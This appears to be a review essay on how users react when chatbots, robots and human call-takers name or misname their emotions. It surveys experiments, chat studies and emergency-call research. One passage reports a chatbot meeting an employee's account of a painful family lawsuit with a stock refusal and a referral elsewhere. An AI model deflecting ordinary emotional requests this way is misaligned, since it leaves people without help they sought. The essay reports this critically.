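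In *Frontline Problem-Solving Effectiveness*, Marinova, Singh and Singh (2018) used video recordings of airline staff dealing with customers' problems to follow words and expressions as each conversation unfolded. Their analysis suggests that visible work on a solution is important and that efforts to build rapport can interfere with it. A stranded passenger may welcome a kind word, then lose patience if the agent keeps sympathising while the last seats on the next flight sell out.

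These findings limit what the human comparison in Han, Yin and Zhang's experiments can prove. Empathy from a human can help on average but still fail when it is a stock phrase or replaces action. The weakness of "I'm sorry" on the telephone also doesn't show that callers felt reactance. They may have ignored it, as people ignore "your call is important to us" until they have heard it many times.

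Repetition probably turns indifference into resentment. A customer who reads "I understand your frustration" once can't tell whether the chatbot wrote it for her, but she can tell it didn't when the same words appear after she gives her order number and again after she confirms her address. In the 2018 conversation in which a chatbot twice said it was sorry to hear that its partner was ill, the angry faces came after the second time. An experiment that shows each participant a single sympathetic reply gives them little chance to notice a script, so it may understate how irritating scripted empathy becomes in a long conversation.

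A company can instruct a chatbot built on a language model to open every reply with an expression of concern. The model can vary its wording, so the customer might get "That sounds frustrating", then "I can see why that would be annoying", then "What a hassle". She may take longer to notice the pattern than she would with a fixed script, but the chatbot has no better reason to think she is upset. If she is calm, each phrase makes another wrong claim about her feelings.

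Separating resentment of scripts from resentment of machines would require an experiment that varied both. Customers with the same billing error could talk to an agent described as human or as a chatbot, and receive a stock phrase in each reply, sympathy that refers to the details of their case, or no sympathy. If customers disliked the stock phrase equally from both agents but liked the specific sympathy from both, they would be objecting to the script. If they liked the chatbot's specific sympathy less than its replies without sympathy, they would be objecting to a machine that comments on their feelings.

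### Customers in a hurry

Chatbot empathy can also harm a customer's experience under certain conditions, particularly when the customer feels short of time, according to *Empathic chatbots* (Juquelier, Poncin and Hazée, 2025). In the paper's three experiments, empathy generally raised satisfaction because it gave customers a stronger sense that somebody was there and made the chatbot's information seem better.

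Surprisingly, sympathy improves perceived information quality even though it adds no information. A customer who feels that the chatbot has paid attention to her may be more confident that its answer applies to her case. Mistaken sympathy should weaken that confidence. If she asks about closing time and the chatbot apologises for her distressing experience before answering, she has reason to doubt that the answer is meant for her question.

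A hurried customer may mind a sentence of sympathy because it suggests that the chatbot hasn't recognised how urgent her request is. Somebody whose train leaves in ten minutes wants a platform number, and if the chatbot first remarks on the stress of travel, she has to keep reading to find it. Reading time alone is a poor explanation, since "I understand how frustrating this must be" is seven words long and takes less than two seconds to read at a typical speed of about 240 words a minute. She loses more time if the chatbot sympathises in a separate message and waits for her to respond, or asks how she is feeling before it looks up her order.

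Customers may also find it a burden to feel that somebody is there. People usually feel some obligation to respond to another person's concern, if only with a "thanks". A customer with time can enjoy that exchange, but one in a hurry may resent having to be polite to a chatbot, or feel rude for ignoring it. Her reaction is closer to reactance than simple impatience would be, because the chatbot started a kind of conversation she did not choose.

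Chatbots may also be especially likely to misread the emotions of hurried customers, who type short messages, leave out "please" and repeat a question if the answer is slow. A chatbot could easily mistake "refund status??" for anger when the customer only wants an answer before a meeting. If it responds with extra sympathy, it gives the most emotional reply to someone with little time to read it, and her next message is likely to be even shorter.

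## What do experiments with mistaken machine empathy show?

In most experiments on machine sympathy, researchers add a sympathetic line to a chatbot's replies without controlling how well it fits each participant. To measure the harm a mistake does, they have to make the machine misread people on purpose. Between 2005 and 2010, a few researchers did this or something close to it, using robots and animated characters that were much less fluent than today's chatbots.

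### A robot that mistook bad for good

*Effects of (in)accurate empathy and situational valence on attitudes towards robots* (2010) reports the most direct of these experiments, in which 133 people watched a video of a robot responding to a person, then rated the robot. The person's situation was either positive or negative, and the robot's response fitted the person's feelings, contradicted them or was neutral. That made six versions, with about 22 viewers each. The mistaken robot treated a bad situation as good or a good one as bad.

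Viewers trusted the robot less when its response didn't match the person's feelings. They were reacting to an actual mistake, unlike the customers who resisted a chatbot that had correctly called them frustrated. But the result mainly shows that a mismatch is worse than a match. It doesn't establish that viewers trusted the mistaken robot less than the neutral one, which a designer would need to know before deciding that the robot shouldn't express empathy.

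In the workplace studies, people forgave human speakers for calling a happy person upset. The fall in trust also gives some reason to doubt that they forgive a machine for the same error. This is only a hint, because most of the fall may have come from the negative situations, where human speakers gained nothing from misreading the emotion either.

In the negative situations, viewers rated the robot's empathic ability higher when it responded as if things were going well, a result that is harder to explain.

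The wording of the questions may explain much of this. The appendix to Cramer's doctoral thesis, *People's responses to autonomous and adaptive systems* (2010), lists the scales from what appears to be the same experiment. The averages below combine all versions of the video.

| Rating | What viewers judged | Average (1 to 7) |
|---|---|---|
| Empathic ability | Whether the robot was patient, cared, showed interest and tried to keep the person from worrying | 3.4 |
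| Empathic accuracy | Whether its statements fitted the person's feelings | 3.8 |
| Dependability | Whether it was capable, knowledgeable and reliable at its task | 4.3 |

The questions about empathic ability did not cover whether the robot had understood anything. Suppose a woman fails a driving test and a robot says, "That went well!" The remark is absurd as a reading of her mood, but a viewer might take it as an attempt to stop her worrying and give the robot credit for trying. "That went badly" would be accurate but would probably sound harsher.

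Viewers may also have assumed that the robot knew the situation was bad and was being cheerful deliberately, as people often are when they tell a friend "You'll be fine" before an operation. The odd result could also partly be chance, because each version had so few viewers.

Whatever the explanation, a chatbot can seem kind even when it misreads a user's emotion. A company that asks customers only whether its chatbot cared about them could count a cheerful but mistaken reply as a success and miss that the same customers trusted its answers less.

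These viewers rated how a robot treated "the person in the movie". Like the people who watched actors in the workplace studies, they did not experience the mistake themselves.

### Comfort that ignores the answer

In *Practical Approaches to Comforting Users with Relational Agents*, Bickmore and Schulman (2007) deliberately upset their participants. Bickmore and Schulman worried that a machine that misjudged people's emotions might leave them angrier than one that noticed none. Designers could then avoid such errors by making users pick their feelings from a menu, but users complained that menus never let them explain.

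Sixteen people, nearly all students, did timed mental arithmetic. The program adjusted the time limit so that they usually got 30 to 40 percent of the answers right, told them the average was 60 percent, and played an irritating sound after every failure. Then Louise, a life-sized animated woman on a large screen, asked how they were feeling.

Each participant did this twice. In one version, they chose from six answers, such as "stressed", "disappointed" and "great", and Louise responded appropriately, with a concerned or happy face. In the other, they could say whatever they liked. A hidden experimenter made Louise nod when they paused, but she always replied, with a blank expression, "Really? That is interesting to hear."

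| Outcome | Menu and fitting comfort | Free speech and neutral reply |
|---|---|---|
| Change in positive feelings, from before the arithmetic to after the conversation | −2.47 | −4.87 |
| Change in negative feelings over the same period | +2.93 | +2.93 |
| Satisfaction with Louise (1 to 7) | 3.20 | 2.60 |
| Liking for Louise (1 to 7) | 3.27 | 2.87 |
| Feeling that Louise cared (1 to 7) | 3.07 | 2.67 |

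Bickmore and Schulman concluded that accurate empathy matters more than free expression, but their statistical evidence is modest. They analysed 15 people on eight outcomes and reported two significant differences, in positive feelings and in satisfaction. The difference in satisfaction just misses significance, because its test value of 2.07 is below the usual two-sided threshold for a sample of that size, about 2.14. Comfort that fitted people's feelings eased negative feelings no more than the other version did, and even with fitting comfort, people rated Louise below the middle of the scale.

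In the free-speech version, too, Louise never attributed the wrong emotion to anyone. She asked people how they felt and then brushed off the answer, and one participant complained that she "didn't seem to respond to anything". The experiment therefore compares a correct acknowledgment with no acknowledgment. Because the machine had raised the subject of feelings itself, saying nothing about them was much more awkward than it would be in reply to a question about opening hours.

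The paper also argues that sophisticated technology for recognising emotions "can actually be counter-productive". That may be true, but Louise used no such technology. In the successful version, participants chose their emotion from a menu, so Louise neither guessed how they felt nor showed uncanny insight into their minds. Even a menu can mislabel people slightly, since someone who feels humiliated by her score has to choose "stressed" or "disappointed".

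Bickmore and Schulman modeled their study on a 1999 experiment in which Klein frustrated people with a computer game and then gave them one of three text programs. The program that expressed empathy reduced their frustration significantly more than one that only let them vent or one that ignored their feelings. Because Klein had deliberately frustrated the players, this is evidence that correct labels help, but a calm player might have found the same text baffling.

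A machine that shows no emotion can bother people even when it has said nothing wrong. In *Evaluating affective feedback of the 3D agent Max* (Becker-Asano, Prendinger and colleagues, 2005), people played a card game against Max, an animated character. Depending on the version, Max showed no emotion, reacted only to its own progress in the game, or responded positively or negatively to the player's emotions. Players found it stressful and irritating when Max showed no negative emotions, and empathic feedback made them more willing to accept it as an equal opponent.

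The experiment with Max shows that people care whether a machine's emotional display suits the occasion, but it offers little evidence about how they react when a machine gets their own feelings wrong. An opponent who gloats over your disappointment has usually recognized it correctly, so the reaction is unfriendly rather than mistaken. People also expect a rival to mind losing, and can be unnerved by one who never does, but they don't expect customer service staff to get upset when they return a product.

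### Emotion labels in an emergency

*Trying too hard* (2010) comes closer to comparing replies that name an emotion with replies that just answer, and its participants received the messages themselves. Forty-four participants searched for something under time pressure while a mobile agent, secretly operated by a human, repeatedly interrupted them to give or ask for information. Some received socially expressive messages, and the rest received plain ones.

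Cramer's appendix appears to contain the messages from this experiment. Participants had to find chemical containers in a building where sensors indicated possible danger.

| Occasion | Plain message | Expressive message |
|---|---|---|
| Bad air in a room | "Do not enter room 5" | "You appear worried about finishing, but please do not enter room 5" |
| A normal pressure reading | The value is within safe limits | "Don't worry", the value is within safe limits, and "This must feel reassuring." |
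| A container found | "Container registered and added to your map." | "Another successful finding, you must be feeling a bit proud now." |
| A dangerous situation | "Leave the building." | "This may be upsetting, but please leave the building." |

The agent was attributing worry, relief and pride to people on the strength of a script. Some of these guesses must have been wrong. Participants rated their emotions on a scale from 1 (negative) to 5 (positive), and the average was 3.8, with nobody below 3.0. That doesn't suggest a group in the grip of anxiety, although the score averages twenty feelings, including alertness, and somebody could easily have been worried for a minute outside room 5. (The appendix and the paper may not describe exactly the same people, because the appendix records 50 answers to one of its questions.)

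The agent's expressive messages didn't make people more willing to do what it asked. They lowered trust in its information and made people less likely to obey its warnings. They also worsened the emotional experience of participants who scored low on trait empathy.

The warning about room 5 suggests how this could happen. "You appear worried about finishing" reminds the reader of her task just before she is asked to stay out of a room where she might finish it. The plain version gives only the instruction and the reason. Remarks about pride or reassurance after every small success may also make the agent sound like a cheerleader, whose warnings are easier to ignore than an alarm's.

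This is the strongest evidence among the early experiments for leaving emotions out, and it comes from what people did rather than from ratings. But it can't isolate the effect of wrong labels. The expressive agent also said "Good job", apologised for interrupting and used "please", so some of the damage may come from chattiness. The experimenters compared a general habit of mentioning feelings with a plain style, and didn't deliberately choose wrong labels. They also ran the comparison in conditions where anybody would want short messages.

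### What people say about chatbots that miss the point

Language models can make far more varied mistakes than a robot with prepared lines. Recent experiments with these models, such as Li and Shih's on anger or Yin, Jia and Wakslak's on feeling heard, varied the supposed author of a reply or added sympathy to it, but they didn't deliberately mislabel anyone's emotions. Users' complaints give some idea of what mismatched empathy from a language model is like.

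Suh and colleagues studied employees who talked to chatbots built on GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2, which are now several generations old, and who could comment on each reply. One employee told the chatbot about the guilt and heartbreak of suing their own sister. The chatbot's default reply in such cases began "I'm really sorry to hear that you're feeling this way", then said that it couldn't provide the help they needed and that they should talk to a professional or someone they trusted. The employee described this as "a 'cry out' for help met with 'I can't help you'".

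"Feeling this way" could hardly be wrong as an emotion label, because it is vague enough to fit guilt, grief or rage equally well. The employee objected to the refusal that followed, and a more precise word for their feelings would not have removed it.

Another employee wrote about the harm their boss was doing to them. The chatbot went straight to solutions and kept pushing the same one even when the employee replied with more about their feelings. The employee rated the reply "Very poor". By contrast, another chatbot earned praise for starting with the user's feeling when it said "I can definitely understand why you're feeling anxious about this situation" before giving advice.

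The clearest misreading in the study concerned meaning rather than emotion. An employee typed "simple steps to adopt", and the chatbot thought this meant adopting a child. The employee wanted to adopt leadership skills, such as being kind but firm, and told the chatbot it should have asked a clarifying question. If it had also congratulated them on starting a family, or sympathised about the hard wait, they would have had to correct a second mistake, this one about their private life.

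Most complaints in the study are that the chatbot overlooked feelings, gave generic lists or offered advice too soon. They provide little evidence about over-reading. Commenting was optional, and Suh and colleagues use the comments as illustrations rather than to measure how common each problem is.

The ratings suggest how users weigh emotional understanding against other things. Users' ratings of whether the chatbot had recognised their feelings agreed closely with their ratings of its overall empathy, more closely than their ratings of any other aspect did. But when employees ranked seven aspects of empathy at the end of the study, they put understanding their point of view first 54 times and understanding their feelings first 36 times. One explained that "answering a question incorrectly but with emotion isn't helpful".

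People who had hardly used chatbots expected something similar. For *Social and Emotional Etiquette of Chatbots*, Svikhnushina and Pu (2020) interviewed 18 people in October 2019, and 16 of them were at least moderately interested in emotionally capable chatbots. Their willingness to use one seemed to depend more on how it would respond to particular emotions than on whether it could detect them. One wanted it to be "happy when you're happy and understanding when you're sad", which differs from sharing every mood. Several said very positive replies from someone they barely knew would be odd and awkward.

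The employees' complaints don't justify rejecting emotional chatbots in general. Suh and colleagues gave one GPT-4 chatbot instructions that encouraged empathy, and it scored between 0.35 and 0.47 points higher on a five-point scale than the other three after adjustment for other factors. But more than half of the conversations concerned personal or work-related issues, and the study asked everyone to rate empathy after each conversation. People who had those problems and knew they would be rating empathy would notice sympathy more than someone asking when a shop closes. The instructions also included reflective questions based on all seven aspects of empathy, so they may have improved the chatbot's grasp of the problem as well as the way it talked about feelings.

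Employees didn't necessarily leave after a bad reply. Conversations with at least one poor rating lasted 11.7 turns on average, compared with 9.5 for the rest. Perhaps people stayed to sort out the misunderstanding, though a longer conversation also gives the chatbot more chances to write a poor reply. Among employees aged 26 to 55, a poor reply reduced willingness to use the chatbot again for the same task by nearly one point on a five-point scale, so conversation length can be a misleading sign of satisfaction.

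### When people believe the label

A user who believes a chatbot's wrong label for her emotion will not complain about it, and she may end up with a false idea of what she feels.

In a classic psychology experiment from the 1960s, Stuart Valins showed men photographs of women while playing what he told them was their own heartbeat. The sounds were fake, but the men tended to prefer the photographs that had seemed to change their heart rate. They treated the false signal as information about what they felt.

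A heartbeat is in one respect more persuasive than a chatbot's remark, because the men couldn't easily check the recording against their own pulse and so had reason to trust the equipment. The returns customer knows that the chatbot has only her typed question to go on. If it calls her frustrated, she can reread the question and see no frustration there. A chatbot that claimed to have analysed her typing speed or voice would be harder to dismiss, whether or not the analysis was accurate.

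A user whose emotion a chatbot has misread is probably easier to persuade about how she comes across than about how she feels. She might add a "sorry" and three exclamation marks to her next message, much as an employee softens his voice after hearing that he seems annoyed. A reader of the transcript would see a friendlier customer and might conclude that the chatbot's label had worked.

A label can also change how people describe a feeling they haven't yet put into words. In the study by Suh and colleagues, the employee who called a remark about pressure and stress "spot on" liked it partly because it gave "more details" about the feelings they had expressed. The remark may have accurately described what the employee already felt. Or the employee may have felt something more like guilt or exhaustion, and accepted "stress" because it was close enough and the chatbot suggested it before they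 had chosen a word themselves.

This makes wrong labels harder to study. If researchers ask people how they feel only after the chatbot replies, a wrong label that has persuaded someone will look correct, so a more persuasive chatbot will seem more accurate. Asking before the reply avoids this problem. Suh and colleagues recorded employees' moods before and after each conversation, so a researcher could compare the first ratings with the emotions the chatbot went on to name. With a short mood questionnaire, though, it would be easier to tell that the chatbot had confused positive and negative feelings than that it had confused guilt and stress.

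Believing a label isn't always harmful. Someone who accepts that she is "a bit tense" may take a walk she needed anyway. The risk is greatest when the label changes what she does next, for example if she drops a justified complaint because she now thinks she is overreacting.

### Wrong colours on other people's messages

The phone app EmotionPush mislabelled emotions every day but caused surprisingly little annoyance. *Challenges in Providing Automatic Affective Feedback in Instant Messaging Applications* (Huang, Huang and Ku, 2017) describes how the app classified incoming Facebook messages into seven emotions and showed each as a colour. A joyful message got a yellow icon, and a coloured bubble stayed on the screen during the conversation. Twenty people aged 18 to 31 used the app for two weeks, during which it recorded 62,378 messages.

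The app misread some messages. It marked "We can leave at 230" as sad and detected fear in a message from someone planning to reset a device that evening. When one person sent five casual messages in a row about being home, the colours indicated four different emotions. The classifier averaged 0.68 on a standard measure where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

Users rated the harm that wrong colours did to their chats at only 0.85 on a scale from 0 to 4, and the helpfulness of correct colours at 2.5. Some enjoyed the mistakes, because an unexpected colour gave them something funny to ask a friend about.

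EmotionPush labelled only the messages its users received, so the colours were about a friend's feelings, and the friend didn't see them. It therefore doesn't show that people don't mind when a machine misreads their own feelings. A user who saw blue beside a message about leaving at half past two had no reason to feel invalidated. A colour is also easier to ignore than a sentence, and it doesn't delay an answer or need a response.

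The rating of 0.85 is also limited as a measure of harm because users could only judge the errors they noticed. If the app coloured a cheerful message red for anger and the user believed it, she would have remembered the colour as correct, and perhaps helpful.

The comments suggest that some users did act on the colours. One said a major advantage of the app was that it showed who was angry and needed to talk immediately. Another would leave a red message unread because it might ruin their mood. If the red was a mistake, a friend with ordinary news would get no reply and not know why. That friend would be outside the study, since Huang and colleagues asked only the people who had installed the app.

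A third user worried that if everyone had such an app, people would "rely on the app too much to determine how they should respond". Huang and colleagues treat this as a concern for further research, and a two-week study of 20 paid volunteers could hardly settle it. Friends can correct a wrong colour by asking each other. A support agent can't easily ask a stranger whose complaint has been marked "angry" by software, and the customer may not know about the label.

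## Does a wrong label escalate a conversation more than saying nothing?

To learn whether its chatbot provokes customers by calling them frustrated, a shop has to randomly choose which customers the chatbot says this to. If the shop only searched its chat logs for the phrase and counted the insults that follow, it might find many even if the phrase did no harm, because chatbots often answer angry messages with sympathy.

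Each customer in such a test would first rate her own feelings in private. The chatbot would then name her emotion wrongly, name it correctly or only answer her question, with the rest of the reply identical. (Calm customers would get either a wrong label or a plain answer.) Coders would score the hostility of every message she sent before and after that reply. For customers who started in the same mood, the researchers would then calculate:

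escalation due to a wrong label = average change in hostility after a wrong label − average change after a plain answer

A positive result would mean that the wrong label made customers more hostile than saying nothing about their feelings.

The coders should not see the chatbot's messages. If they read "I can tell you're upset," they may find anger in the customer's next message that they would otherwise have missed. They also need a rule for coding "I'm not upset", which corrects the chatbot and may or may not be hostile. Researchers must also track customers who leave, because if a wrong label drives the angriest ones away, those who remain could look calmer than the customers who got a plain answer.

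The test would also have to be large. Suppose 5 percent of customers turn hostile after a plain answer and 8 percent after a wrong label (both figures are invented). By a common rule of thumb, a test with about an 80 percent chance of detecting that difference needs 16 × 0.065 × 0.935 ÷ 0.03², or about 1,080, customers in each group. Here 0.065 is the average of the two rates, 0.935 is one minus that average, and 0.03 is the difference between the rates. Tests that measure trust ratings usually need far fewer people, which may be one reason researchers so seldom measure hostility.

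### Comparisons with a silent or neutral reply

None of the experiments in the table meets all of these conditions, but each compares a speaker who mentioned emotion with one who mentioned it much less or not at all.

| Experiments | Whose emotion | Was the label wrong? | What researchers measured | What did better |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yu, Berg and Zlatev | A colleague's | In some versions | Trust | A label, even one that called a happy person upset; calling an unhappy person happy did no better than silence |
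| *Getting to the Heart of Conflict* | Team members' | Nobody checked | Negative expression | Labels from a leader; results for peers were mixed |
| *Effects of (in)accurate empathy* | That of a person in a video | In a third of the versions | Trust in a robot | A right response beat a wrong one; wrong against neutral is unclear |
| *Trying too hard* | People searching against the clock | Nobody checked, but some must have been | Trust, obedience to warnings | Plain messages |
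| Bickmore and Schulman | Students after a frustrating test | Rarely, since they chose from a menu | Positive feelings, satisfaction | Labels |
| Klein | Players of a frustrating game | Probably not | Frustration | Labels |
| Han, Yin and Zhang | Customers after a service failure | Probably not, for most | Competence, satisfaction | Chatbot replies without sympathy |
| Juquelier and colleagues | Customers, some in a hurry | Nobody checked | Satisfaction | Sympathy in general, though it could backfire with hurried customers |
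| Li and Shih | Employees recalling an incident that angered them | Nobody checked | Fall in anger | Labels |
| Brun and colleagues | People imagining a computer fault | Nobody checked | Trust, problems solved | The emotional chatbot on trust; neither on problems solved |
| Greville-Harris and colleagues | Volunteers doing impossible arithmetic | No, but one group heard that their stress was excessive | Feeling safe, willingness to return | No feedback beat dismissal and matched validation |
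| McCormick-Huhn and Shields | An angry employee in a story | "Oversensitive" dismissed real anger | Onlookers' ratings | Silence, on one rating of six in one of two samples |

Only Yu, Berg and Zlatev and the robot video researchers deliberately mislabeled emotions. Of these, only Yu, Berg and Zlatev made a clear comparison between wrong labels and silence, and it was about trust in a human speaker.

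Labels mostly worked well where an experimenter had upset people or asked about their feelings, because a reply that ignored emotion missed the subject of the conversation. Plain replies worked well where people were trying to get something done, such as searching a building or sorting out a failed purchase. The teams were an exception, since they benefited when a leader mentioned feelings even though they had a deal to negotiate. But they were negotiating with each other, so a colleague's bad mood could hold up the deal, whereas a customer's mood doesn't stop a chatbot from looking up a closing time.

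The findings conflict partly because the researchers measured different things. The experiments with teams and with people searching a building both measured behaviour and had opposite results, but the building searches measured whether people ignored a warning, which isn't hostile. The team experiments therefore come closest to measuring escalation, and their results favour speaking up, at least for human leaders who probably read their colleagues correctly most of the time.

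### Anger on emergency lines

Callers to emergency services are often furious or terrified, and the call-taker has to keep them talking. In *Emotion labor at 911*, Tracy and Tracy (1998) drew on about 100 hours of observation at a centre in the western United States that handled an average of 3,087 calls a day. They describe an important part of the job as "channeling" a caller's anger or hysteria so the call-taker can get the information she needs.

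In one observed emergency call, a woman cried that a man had a shotgun while her two brothers shouted at each other in the background. She did not realise that the police were already coming, and when the call-taker asked more questions, she yelled, "Can't you hear them? Send someone soon!" The call-taker told her that the police were on their way and kept asking. Saying "You sound frightened" would have been accurate, but it would not have corrected her belief that nobody was coming. It is unknown whether the correction calmed her, because she stopped answering and the line went dead after a loud bang.

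Emergency callers often think questions delay help. *Emotion labor at 911* reports that many disliked answering them, and *Operators managing callers' sense of urgency*, an analysis of calls to a medical emergency number, found that questioning frequently annoyed and angered callers. Cursing and interrupted calls were not uncommon. If a chatbot writes "I understand your frustration. What is your order number?" for the second time, an angry reply may therefore be a reaction to the question rather than the label. A test of emotion labels has to use the same questions in every group.

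The centre's training manuals set out eight rules about emotion. Call-takers had to show interest, avoid sounding bored or uncaring, steer callers firmly back to the information needed and never argue about whether a problem was a proper emergency. None of the rules called for naming the caller's emotion. This suggests that a service can show concern through its manner and its attention to the problem. It doesn't prove that naming emotions makes callers angrier, since nobody compared call-takers who named them with those who didn't.

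Emergency call-takers had their own words for callers' emotions, though they mostly used them among themselves. One said that anybody in their right mind would have every right to be hysterical after a drive-by shooting, but that from the call-taker's end "they don't have the right to be hysterical". Whalen and Zimmerman (1998), in *Observations on the display and management of emotion in naturally occurring activities*, treat "hysteria" as an everyday name for a kind of emotional display, and a call-taker has only the display to judge by.

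Open fights between callers and call-takers were rare. In a companion study of the same centre, *Rudeness at 911*, Tracy and Tracy analysed two calls in which the call-takers became angry and used both their tone of voice and what they said to attack the caller's "face", the respectable image that people try to maintain in front of others. When both people are angry, each rude remark gives the other person a reason to reply in kind. A chatbot doesn't lose its temper, so a quarrel with one doesn't escalate in this way, but it can keep repeating whatever annoyed the customer.

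The closest case to a caller being told to calm down appears in *Forensic Review*, from IAED Journal, a trade magazine for dispatchers. In 2008, a 17-year-old called for help after her father fell and had a seizure three weeks after brain surgery. Nobody had answered her first call. She swore as the second one connected, then asked for an ambulance and gave her address. The police sergeant on duty told her she didn't need to swear and should slow down. She said "OK", swore again as she repeated her request, and he hung up.

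It is unclear whether the sergeant's tone-policing made matters worse. The girl swore once before he commented on her language and once afterwards, so a coder who counted swear words would find no escalation on her side. The sergeant escalated by ending the call. He had also read her correctly as frantic, and he had not told her that an ambulance was coming. Her second outburst could have been a response to the rebuke, the delay or her father's condition.

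IAED Journal's *The Angry Caller* warns that a dispatcher who says "Let me see if I understand you correctly" and then misdescribes the situation gives an angry caller "more ammunition" and may lose the caller's confidence for the rest of the call. This advice is based on experience, not data, and it concerns mistakes about events. If it also holds for emotions, an angry customer should react worse to a wrong label than to a plain answer, because the label gives her something new to attack.

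### Angry customers and humanlike chatbots

Companies often give chatbots names, faces and friendly manners, which may please some customers and irritate others. *Blame the Bot* (Crolic, Thomaz and colleagues, 2022) examined how customers' reactions to these humanlike features depend on whether they are angry. The study did not test emotion labels, but customers may react similarly to a chatbot that sympathises, since it is also behaving like a person.

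Their first study used 461,689 conversations between customers of a European mobile-phone company and its chatbot, which appeared as a cartoon young woman with her own profile page. Software measured anger by the share of angry words in each customer's messages. Customers who called the chatbot by its name presumably saw it as more human. Using the name was associated with lower satisfaction among customers who used some angry words, but there was no significant difference among those who used none.

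The link is fairly weak evidence. It barely reached statistical significance, and customers rated only 7.5 percent of the conversations, although the analysis adjusted for who chose to leave a rating. An angry customer might also use a chatbot's name sarcastically, as in "Thanks for nothing" followed by the name, which would be a sign of dissatisfaction rather than its cause.

Crolic and colleagues first assumed that customers arrived angry, but further analysis of the logs indicated that anger also arose from the exchange itself. They mention the number of exchanges and how much the chatbot's confidence in its understanding varied from one message to the next. A chatbot that interprets a customer's first message correctly but not her second may thus provoke anger without mentioning emotion. But the researchers averaged anger over each conversation, so their results can't show which message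 set it off.

In the experiments that followed, people imagined a problem with a camera order and described it in a simulated chat. Some chatted with an "Automated Customer Service Center", and others with "Jamie", which had a face and wrote in the first person. Higher numbers in the table are better for the company.

| Imagined situation | Outcome | Automated centre | Jamie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broken camera, with extra details to cause anger | Satisfaction (1 to 5) | 2.58 | 2.09 |
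| Broken camera, without those details | Satisfaction (1 to 5) | 3.16 | 3.44 (not a significant difference) |
| A version written to cause sadness | Satisfaction (1 to 5) | 1.90 | 2.53 |
| Question about a camera, angry customer, unclear answer | Opinion of the company (1 to 7) | 5.06 | 4.28 |
| Question about a camera, angry customer, unclear answer | Intention to buy (1 to 7) | 3.57 | 2.73 |

Jamie did worse than the automated centre with angry customers and better with sad ones. Crolic and colleagues suggest that anger moves people to overcome obstacles, assign blame and punish, whereas sadness makes them less active. If so, confusing the two could be harmful even though both emotions are unpleasant. A chatbot might offer an angry customer the warm, personal manner that suits a sad one.

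The researchers attribute the angry customers' reaction to disappointment. Before the chat, people expected more of Jamie than of the automated centre (5.50 against 4.94 on a seven-point scale that covered, among other things, whether it would take action and say things to calm them down). Afterwards, they rated the two about equally. In a later experiment, Jamie told people that it was "just a bot" and that they shouldn't get their hopes up, which removed the difference in expectations. The statistical support is mixed. Higher expectations accounted for part of the fall in angry customers' intention to buy, but this effect did not differ significantly between angry and neutral customers.

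Sympathy could create the same disappointment. "I completely understand how upsetting this is" sounds like the start of an effort to help, so the customer may begin to expect a refund before the chatbot says it can't issue one. A plain "I can't issue refunds in this chat" would also be unwelcome, but it wouldn't raise her hopes first.

The "neutral" customers in these experiments may still have been angry. When other people read the broken-camera story without the infuriating details, they expected to feel anger of 5.46 out of 7, compared with 6.06 for the angry version. For the later story about a camera's features, the ratings were 3.63 for the neutral version and 5.46 for the angry one. The neutral customers in the first experiment may therefore have been about as angry as the angry customers in the later ones, so it is hard to say how angry a customer had to be before Jamie became a liability.

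The researchers also didn't measure hostility. Participants spent much of the chat choosing answers from drop-down menus, which gave them little opportunity to be rude. An angry customer may give a low rating to retaliate against the company, but the rating comes after the conversation and can't make it worse.

### When silence is the mistake

A reply that ignores a customer's emotion can still help by answering their question, but ignoring the question gives them no help. In *EmoUS*, Lin, Feng and colleagues (2023) built software that imitates users with a goal, such as finding a restaurant, and generates an emotion with each message. They examined 1,000 conversations between this simulated user and a booking system. The simulated user was dissatisfied 65 percent of the time when the system ignored a request, compared with 4.1 percent when the system responded to it. It was dissatisfied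 about as often when the system took the same action twice in a row as when the system ignored a request.

The users in these conversations were simulated, and Lin and colleagues say that people still need to check how lifelike the simulation is. But the software had learned from real dialogues in which annotators had marked users' emotions, so the pattern is probably not arbitrary. It suggests that a chatbot annoys users far more reliably by failing to answer a request than by not mentioning how they feel.

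Silence about feelings is much harder to defend when the feeling is the reason for the contact. A call-taker who asked a suicidal caller only for an address would be ignoring the emergency. *Suicide Announcement Calls to Emergency Services* examines seven full or partial calls in which people said they intended to kill themselves. It considers how call-takers respond to the caller's emotion, including when they respond late or not at all, and whether a timely response could influence what the caller does. Seven calls are too few to establish how much difference the timing makes.

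A wrong label is also less likely in these calls, because someone who has announced a suicide attempt has given the listener good reason to say he sounds desperate. The worse error is to understate the feeling, for example by telling him he seems "a bit low", because that could suggest that the listener doesn't believe him.

Listeners can show concern without naming an emotion. *Managing Suicide Threats in Emergency Calls* (2024) analyses one 911 call in which the call-taker used routine features of conversation, such as turn-taking, topic changes, requests and small signals of listening, to keep a suicidal man on the phone and try to persuade him to put down his weapon. A chatbot can't say "mm-hm" while somebody is typing, so it may need to say that it is paying attention sooner than a person on the phone would.

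Practical help can also respond to a feeling. Tracy and Tracy describe a young woman living alone who called in tears late one night because a man with a deep voice had phoned her and said he was a stranger. The call-taker asked whether her doors had bolts, suggested that she stay with friends that night, and told her to buy a second bolt and a phone that could trace calls. The account doesn't mention the call-taker saying anything about her fear, but all of the advice addressed it. A chatbot could do something similar for a customer whose rent is due tomorrow by telling her exactly when her refund will arrive.

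Sad customers preferred Jamie to the automated centre, which is another reason not to assume that the plainest reply is safest for everyone. If a widow wrote to close her late husband's account, most people would acknowledge his death. "I'm sorry for your loss" does that without telling her how she feels. A reply that only requested the death certificate would probably seem cold.

### Does naming a feeling make it stronger?

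Research on "affect labelling" has often supported the view that naming a feeling makes it less intense, though some people worry that talking about anger makes it worse. In many of these experiments, people feel less distress when they see something unpleasant, such as a frowning face, together with a word such as "sadness". But the word may describe the face rather than the viewer's own feeling, and not every experiment has found the effect.

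Nook, Satpute and Ochsner (2021), in *Emotion Naming Impedes Both Cognitive Reappraisal and Mindful Acceptance Strategies*, asked 80 people to look at 24 unpleasant pictures twice and rate their feelings each time. During the second viewing, one group just looked again. Another said aloud the main emotion each picture aroused. A third tried to feel better by imagining a less upsetting story behind the picture, a technique called reappraisal. A fourth named the emotion and then reappraised. The table gives the average change in unpleasant feeling on a seven-point scale.

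| What people did | Without naming the emotion | After naming the emotion |
|---|---|---|
| Only looked | −0.06 | +0.03 |
| Tried to see the picture differently | −1.66 | −0.63 |

Naming an emotion did not make it significantly stronger or weaker, but people who named it first got less than half as much relief from reappraisal. Part of this may have been because they had to fit both tasks into the same 12 seconds. A second experiment with 60 people therefore allowed six seconds for reappraisal whether or not they had named the emotion first. The difference shrank to about a quarter of a point but remained. It was about as large when people tried to accept the feeling and let it pass.

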